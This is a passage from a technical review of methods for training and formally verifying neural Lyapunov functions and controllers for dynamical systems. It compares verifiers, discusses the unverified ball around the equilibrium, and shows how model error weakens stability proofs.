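For the final proof, Li and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN to continuous time, where the Lie derivative multiplies the network's gradient by the equations of motion and linear bounds on products are loose. They derived tighter linear bounds for the derivative of tanh. They also avoided rerunning the whole check for every candidate size of the region, as earlier methods did. When their method finds a counterexample, it shrinks the region to exclude it and continues, because the boxes it has already verified remain valid.

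The third column below compares the region's average volume with that of the best earlier method. The last column gives the strongest check the full region passed.

| System | State variables | Volume ratio | Seconds, dReal / α,β-CROWN | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 2.9 | 39,265 / 3.9 | formal proof |
| Double integrator | 2 | 2.3 | 359 / 3.0 | formal proof |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 6.0 | 1,480 / 3.6 | formal proof |
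| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 3.8 | 1,709 / 3.9 | formal proof |
| Path tracking, wide control limits | 2 | 5.1 | 114 / 3.8 | formal proof |
| Path tracking, narrow control limits | 2 | 5.0 | 142 / 3.7 | formal proof |
| Cartpole | 4 | 330 | no result / 76,443 | formal proof |
| Planar aircraft (PVTOL) | 6 | 383 | none | search for counterexamples |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 149,000 | none | search for counterexamples |
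| Ducted fan | 6 | no earlier result | none | search for counterexamples |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | no earlier result | none | simulated trajectories |

The abstract reports regions 5 to 150,000 times larger and verification 40 to 10,000 times faster, but the lower ends in the paper's tables are about 2.3 and 30. The speed gain on two-variable systems is still large and consistent. The 150,000 figure calls for more caution because it comes from the planar quadrotor, where nobody has proved the larger region valid, while the earlier methods were designed to produce regions that a verifier can prove valid. Volume also exaggerates differences in six dimensions, where a region 150,000 times larger is only about seven times as wide in each direction.

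The cartpole took 21 hours to verify, and none of the larger systems was fully verified. For the planar quadrotor, α,β-CROWN needed 58 hours to verify a very thin shell around one sublevel set. This proves that the quadrotor never leaves the set, but not that it approaches the equilibrium. For the twelve-variable quadrotor, more than a million simulated trajectories all converged, but long searches often found states that violate the Lyapunov condition.

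Neural Lyapunov Control is missing from the comparison because Li and colleagues found an error in its published code for path following. The controller in that code has no constant term, so it outputs zero at the origin. A vehicle needs nonzero steering to stay on a circle, so the origin is not an equilibrium and the stability proof does not apply. The error affects one of the four systems in the 2019 paper.

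### Up to eight state variables

Some networks meet part of the Lyapunov conditions by construction, which leaves less to check. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use

$$V(x)=\tfrac12\|G(x)-G(0)\|^2,$$

where the design of the network $G$ guarantees that the distance between two outputs is at least $\mu$ times and at most $\nu$ times the distance between the inputs. $V$ therefore lies between $\tfrac12\mu^2\|x\|^2$ and $\tfrac12\nu^2\|x\|^2$. It is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere whatever the training does, and a mixed-integer program has to check only that it falls.

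Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested this on two systems with two state variables each, using certificates with about 340 parameters. For the pendulum, the structured network's certified area averaged 132, compared with 40 for an ordinary network and 60 for a plain quadratic function. They then enlarged the certified regions without retraining, by checking one ring after another around the training domain until a check failed. After this, the quadratic function had the largest region for path tracking, averaging 56 compared with 24 for the structured network. So a more flexible certificate is not always better, at least for small systems. They still begin by training the controller to imitate LQR, because training from random weights often failed.

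Simplifying the dynamics also makes verification easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark based on the planar quadrotor, in which a small ReLU network replaces the equations of motion. The model has six inputs and 275 parameters. Each of the 80 tasks is to check whether the Lyapunov condition holds in a randomly chosen shell between two values of $V$, and the time limits average about half a minute. A proof about this network applies to the quadrotor's own equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

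α,β-CROWN won the competition overall. Second place went to Vibecheck, a program that its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The ranking combines 24 benchmarks, many of them about image classification, so it does not show which program is best at Lyapunov problems. Ladner and colleagues do conclude that the leading programs all combine bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. The programs can also be wrong: the organisers counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth.

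Wei and colleagues went further with the original equations by using Lipschitz networks, whose design limits how steeply the output can change. They derive bounds on the network's curvature from this limit. Their program evaluates the Lyapunov condition at the centre of each box and uses the bounds to cover the rest of the box. The times below are for checking that $V$ falls, for a network with one hidden layer of 128 units.

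| System | State variables | dReal | Wei and colleagues, on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | about 989 seconds; two of four runs exceeded 1 hour | 0.7 seconds |
| Cartpole | 4 | over 4 hours | 13 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | over 6 hours | 8.4 minutes |
| Robot arm with four joints | 8 | over 12 hours | 9.5 hours |

α,β-CROWN took 4.4 seconds on the pendulum. It stopped with errors or invalid numbers on the other three systems, so the speed of the two methods cannot be compared there.

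The planar quadrotor took Wei and colleagues minutes, whereas Li and colleagues could not fully verify theirs. The main difference is probably the size of the region, though the two vehicles also differ in mass and size. Wei and colleagues searched a box with a volume of about 1.5, while the region Li and colleagues left unproved has a volume of 6.6 million. The robot arm's domain is also small, with its three rotating joints at most 0.5 to 0.6 radians from the equilibrium. Wei and colleagues also start from LQR, and report that training from random weights frequently fails on high-dimensional systems.

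The arm, with eight state variables, is the largest system in these studies for which a program fully checked a learned Lyapunov function, except in a small ball around the equilibrium. The larger networks were verified for smaller systems. Wei and colleagues verified one with three hidden layers of 128 units for the cartpole in 78 seconds, and Vertovec and colleagues verified a barrier network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units for a system with at most four state variables. Alavi and colleagues could certify 13,659 oscillators only because monotonicity meant they did not have to search every box.

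Halving the limit on the function's steepness cut the arm's time to 5.1 hours, but a very flat function is harder to train. In the table, each additional pair of state variables multiplies the GPU time by a larger factor (19, then 38, then 68). If the next factor were also 68, a ten-variable system would take nearly four weeks, though this is only a rough estimate because the systems also differ in other ways.

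## What is left unproved when a controller passes the check?

An "unsat" result does not cover the small ball around the equilibrium that the solver skips, or any difference between the equations and the machine. Researchers have since found ways to extend the proof to the ball. Differences between the equations and the machine are harder to account for, because every method requires some assumption about the machine.

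### Why the check fails near the equilibrium

The system $\dot x=-x+x^2$ with $V=x^2$ has the Lie derivative $-2x^2+2x^3$, which is negative for every $x$ below 1 except 0, so the equilibrium at 0 is asymptotically stable. The 2019 experiments ran dReal with $\delta=0.01$, so the solver may report a counterexample wherever the Lie derivative is above $-0.01$. At $x=0.05$ it is $-0.00475$, so the solver may report that point although the condition holds there. $V$ has the same problem, since it is below 0.01 whenever $|x|<0.1$. Both quantities shrink with the square of the distance from 0, so a $\delta$ one hundred times smaller makes the problem region only ten times narrower. Bound propagation is also affected. Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, explains that both sides of the inequality vanish at the equilibrium, so states arbitrarily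 close to it can look like counterexamples to any of these verifiers.

Some of the violations near the origin are real. A trained network almost never has a slope of exactly zero at the origin. Suppose training produces $V=x^2+0.02x$ instead of $x^2$. This function is negative between $-0.02$ and 0, and it rises along trajectories between $-0.01$ and 0. Farther out, $V$ meets both conditions, so a check that skips a ball of radius 0.1 around the origin would pass it.

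### What the excluded ball costs

In the final checks of 2019, the excluded radius $\sqrt\varepsilon$ was 0.2 for the pendulum, whose verified domain has radius 6; 0.1 for path following, with a domain of radius 0.8; and 0.1 for the two-link robot, with a domain of radius 0.5. The robot's excluded radius is a fifth of its domain's radius, which is hard to reconcile with the NeurIPS paper's condition that $\sqrt\varepsilon$ be much smaller than both 1 and the size of the domain. The training setting, $\varepsilon=0.25$, excludes a radius of 0.5, which is the robot's entire verified domain.

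Chang, Roohi and Gao argue that excluding the ball avoids numerical failures such as arithmetic underflow, that states inside it correspond to "physically insignificant" disturbances, and that the ball does not affect the level sets outside it. The numerical argument is sound, but whether the disturbances are insignificant depends on the machine. A motionless pendulum leaning by 11 degrees is still inside its ball. Every trajectory that converges ends in the ball, even though it fills only about 0.1% of the pendulum's domain.

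The check therefore proves only practical stability, which means the system ends up in a small region around the equilibrium but might circle there forever or come to rest away from the equilibrium. That region can be larger than the ball, because $V$ may rise inside the ball and let the system leave again, though only as far as the smallest sublevel set that contains the whole ball. With $V=x^2+4y^2$ and a ball of radius 0.1, this set reaches out to 0.2 along the $x$-axis. The set must also fit inside the verified domain, so if the two-link robot's sublevel sets are ellipsoids, they can be at most five times as long as they are wide.

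Training penalises a nonzero $V(0)$, but the falsifier never checks for one, because the origin lies inside the excluded ball. A nonzero $V(0)$ is harmless on its own, since adding a constant to $V$ changes neither its Lie derivative nor the shapes of its sublevel sets. A more serious gap is that the falsifier doesn't check whether the system stays at the origin when it starts there. Li and colleagues found an error of this kind in the published path-following code.

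Neural Lyapunov Control slightly relaxes the conditions for the ducted fan and the linked robots, so it verifies the strict conditions only for the two systems with two state variables, one of which is path following. The relaxation may leave a further gap. If the relaxed condition lets the Lie derivative reach zero or more, the system could stall or drift even outside the ball. The paper refers readers to its website for the effect of the relaxation.

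### Closing the gap

For the pendulum, the linear approximation removes much of the doubt. Near the upright position, gravity pushes the pendulum over with a torque of about $0.74\,\theta$, assuming the mass of 0.15 and length of 0.5 that later work uses for this benchmark. The learned controller pushes back about thirty times as hard and also damps the motion, so the pendulum behaves like a damped spring and converges from any state close enough to upright. It still has to be proved that all the states the solver skipped are close enough.

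Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, prove this with two Lyapunov functions, a quadratic one near the equilibrium and a neural one farther out. They name the 2019 paper among the approaches that leave out a neighbourhood of the origin. Write the system as $\dot x=Ax+g(x)$, where $A$ is the linear approximation and $g$ is the remainder. For a positive definite matrix $Q$, the equation $PA+A^{\top}P=-Q$ gives a quadratic function $V_P=x^{\top}Px$ with the Lie derivative

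$$-x^{\top}Qx+2x^{\top}Pg(x).$$

The first term is negative, so the proof has to show that the second is smaller in size. Comparing them directly would bring back the old problem, because both vanish at the origin. By the mean value theorem, however, the second term is at most $\|x\|^2$ times the largest value of $2\|P\,Dg\|$ between the origin and $x$, where $Dg$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. The factor $\|x\|^2$ then cancels, and the solver only has to check that

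$$2\,\|P\,Dg(x)\|\le r$$

throughout an ellipsoid around the origin, where $r$ is slightly less than the smallest eigenvalue of $Q$. For $\dot x=-x+x^2$ and $V_P=x^2$, we have $P=1$, $Q=2$ and $Dg=2x$, so the condition is $4|x|\le r$, with $r$ just under 2. At $x=0.05$ the solver now compares 0.2 with almost 2, and an error of 0.01 no longer matters. The condition holds for $|x|$ up to almost 0.5.

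The solver then checks that the neural function decreases along trajectories everywhere between an inner and an outer sublevel set, that the inner set lies inside the ellipsoid, and that the outer set doesn't touch the edge of the domain. If all three conditions hold, a trajectory that starts in the outer set reaches the ellipsoid in finite time and converges from there. *LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) turned this procedure into a software tool, which also extends the quadratic function beyond the first ellipsoid where it can, so that the neural function has a smaller region to cover.

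The certified region can still be large after the repair. For a model of two connected power generators, Liu and colleagues verified 82.5% of the true region of attraction, compared with 18.5% for a sum-of-squares function of degree six. For an easy version of the Van der Pol oscillator, the results were much closer, at 95.6% and 94.2%. They also verified a network of ten coupled oscillators with 20 state variables in about 13 hours by training a function for each oscillator and combining the proofs. They did not train a controller in any of these examples, so the results show that the gap can be closed, but not that training a controller and a Lyapunov function together still works with the stricter check.

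The quadratic function exists only if the linear approximation is itself stable. The system $\dot x=-x^3$ converges to 0, but its linear approximation is $\dot x=0$, which tells us nothing. Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, removes this restriction for systems whose leading terms near the equilibrium are stable, even if those terms are cubic. The Lyapunov function is a product,

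$$H(x)=V_p(x)\,e^{N(x)-N(0)},$$

where $V_p$ is a function already proved valid for the leading terms and $N$ is a neural network. For $\dot x=-x^3$ and $V_p=x^2$, the Lie derivative of $H$ is the exponential factor times $-2x^4-x^5N'(x)$. Close to 0 the first term dominates whatever the network's weights are, so training cannot spoil the proof there. dReal and α,β-CROWN both verified this kind of function on two systems with two state variables, in 346 to 1,045 seconds and 20 to 53 seconds respectively. One of these systems has leading terms for which no polynomial Lyapunov function exists. For a system with ten state variables, the evidence is about a million random samples, none of which violated the condition.

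In *Verifiable Error Bounds*, Liu instead uses a single network and subtracts its value and slope at the origin. Within 0.1 of the origin, α,β-CROWN bounds a second derivative, which does not vanish at the equilibrium. Outside that radius, it checks the Lyapunov condition directly. For a pendulum and a network with 400 hidden units, this took two minutes.

Other recent work, including that of Li and colleagues and of Ledesma Martin and Pauli, still excludes a region. Huang, Li and Yin (2026), in *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions*, leave out a ball for the same numerical reasons as in 2019, but they state explicitly that only practical stability follows. Their claim that the system eventually stays inside the ball is slightly too strong, since it may leave again. For small systems with a stable linear approximation, excluding a ball is now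 optional, since an extra check could replace it.

### When the equations are wrong

Even a proof that covers the equilibrium applies to the equations and not to the machine. Suppose $f$ describes the machine's true motion under its controller, $\varphi$ is the model used in the proof, and the two never differ by more than $\eta$. Then

$$\nabla V\cdot f=\nabla V\cdot\varphi+\nabla V\cdot(f-\varphi)\le\nabla V\cdot\varphi+\eta\,\|\nabla V\|.$$

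$V$ is therefore certain to fall on the real machine if the model satisfies the tighter condition

$$\nabla V\cdot\varphi<-\eta\,\|\nabla V\|.$$

With $V=x^2$ and the model $\dot x=-x$, this becomes $-2x^2<-2\eta|x|$, which holds only for $|x|>\eta$. Nothing is proved for $|x|\le\eta$, and a better certificate would not help, because the true system might be $\dot x=-x+\eta$, which comes to rest at $\eta$ instead of 0. Model error therefore widens the unproved gap around the equilibrium. The gap can close only if the error shrinks as the state approaches the equilibrium, for example because the linear approximation there is known exactly.

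Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, apply this idea to the 2019 method. One network learns the equations of motion from data. The learner then trains a controller and a Lyapunov function for the learned equations, and dReal checks the tighter condition. To bound $\eta$, they compare each combination of state and command with the nearest sample:

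$$\eta\le a+(K_f+K_\varphi)\,s.$$

Here $a$ is the largest error at any sample, $s$ is the largest distance to the nearest sample, and $K_f$ and $K_\varphi$ are upper bounds on how steeply the true and learned equations can change. For path following, $a=0.007$, $K_f=45$, $K_\varphi=108$ and $s=0.0001$, which gives $\eta\approx0.022$. The gradient of $V$ is at most 4.43, so the Lie derivative has to stay below about $-0.099$, and the check used a bound of $-0.1$.

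Requiring the same margin everywhere is simpler than scaling it with the gradient, but it leaves a larger gap. In the example with $V=x^2$ on $|x|\le1$, the constant margin would be $2\eta$, and the condition would hold only for $|x|>\sqrt\eta$. For $\eta=0.01$, the unproved region then reaches to 0.1 instead of 0.01. The experiments also exclude more than those of 2019. By the formula that dReal checks, the excluded radius is 0.32 out of 0.8 for path following and 0.63 out of 4 for the pendulum. (Elsewhere the paper treats $\varepsilon$ itself as the radius, which would make them 0.1 and 0.4.)

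Zhou and colleagues tested the method on these two systems and on a Van der Pol oscillator without a controller, for which they used nine million data points. They report larger regions of attraction than LQR gives, and all three Lyapunov functions were also valid for the true equations. The controllers are nonlinear because they pass a weighted sum through a tanh function to keep the output within the motor's limits.

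The guarantee assumes noise-free data, a known linear approximation at the equilibrium, and a known $K_f$. For path following, Zhou and colleagues computed $K_f$ from the true equations, which a user with an unknown system would not have. Going from practical stability to convergence also requires the excluded ball to lie inside a region that a quadratic Lyapunov function covers, which they assume without checking.

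The sample spacing is the weakest point. Path following has two state variables and a command between $-5$ and 5. Comparing volumes, at least five trillion samples would be needed to have one within 0.0001 of every combination of state and command. Sampling only the commands the controller gives would take far fewer, but Zhou and colleagues describe sampling the states and commands uniformly. The bound on $\eta$ is therefore mathematically correct, but the experiments probably did not meet its conditions everywhere.

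The path-following controller also shows how the excluded ball can hide a mistake from the solver. At the origin, the controller should steer at the rate that keeps the vehicle on the circle, which is 1 if the vehicle's speed is 1. The printed formula gives $5\tanh(0.1974)\approx0.974$. The constant seems to be the arctangent of 0.2, but the correct rate requires the inverse hyperbolic tangent of 0.2, which is about 0.2027. The vehicle would settle about 0.001 away from the path, which is harmless here.

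### Known terms, or no model at all

Much less data is needed if the form of the equations is known. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, assume that the motion is a weighted sum of terms from a known list, so only the weights are unknown. A pendulum's angular acceleration, for instance, is a weighted sum of $\sin\theta$, $\dot\theta$ and the motor's command. Three suitable noise-free measurements determine the three weights exactly, so $\eta$ is zero. The list may contain unnecessary terms, as long as the data are varied enough to tell all the terms apart.

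Hu and colleagues then train both networks on the identified equations. An SMT solver checks the region outside a small ball around the equilibrium, and an analysis of the linear approximation covers the inside, so the proof includes the area that the solver leaves out. For noisy data, they derive conditions that must hold for every set of weights consistent with the measurements. But the proof does not apply to the real system if the list of terms is incomplete, for example if the pendulum has a kind of friction that is not on the list. The method also needs measurements of both the state and its rate of change, and the equilibrium must be known in advance.

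Two of the 2019 authors went further and dispensed with the model. Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, train a controller by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards. Alongside it they train a "critic", a network that plays the part of the Lyapunov function. The critic's training minimises the same Lyapunov risk as in 2019, but estimates the Lie derivative from two consecutive states $s$ and $s'$, a time $\Delta t$ apart:

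$$\frac{V(s')-V(s)}{\Delta t}.$$

The critic never uses the reward. It affects the controller through a penalty on actions after which $V$ rises, so a robot rewarded for running fast can still learn to keep its balance.

In return, Chang and Gao give up certifying a true Lyapunov function. They rely on a 2020 theorem about "almost Lyapunov" functions, which allows $V$ to fall too slowly, or rise, in scattered pockets of the state space. If each pocket is small enough, the system passes through it quickly, and $V$ falls more outside the pocket than it rises inside. The system then stays within the outer sublevel set and ends up near an inner one, which is again practical stability. To find the pockets, Chang and Gao propose evaluating the Lie derivative at the centre of every cell of a fine grid. The right spacing depends on how steeply the Lie derivative can change, which is hard to know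 without a model.

The method learned to control a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables, which an earlier method with a Lyapunov critic failed to do. In a driving task, all the methods learned to follow the training path, but Chang and Gao report that theirs also followed a new path well. They also report that the quadrotor's critic meets the almost Lyapunov conditions within one of its level sets. In twelve dimensions, a grid with only ten cells per axis would have a trillion cells, so this result is better read as evidence from samples than as a proof.
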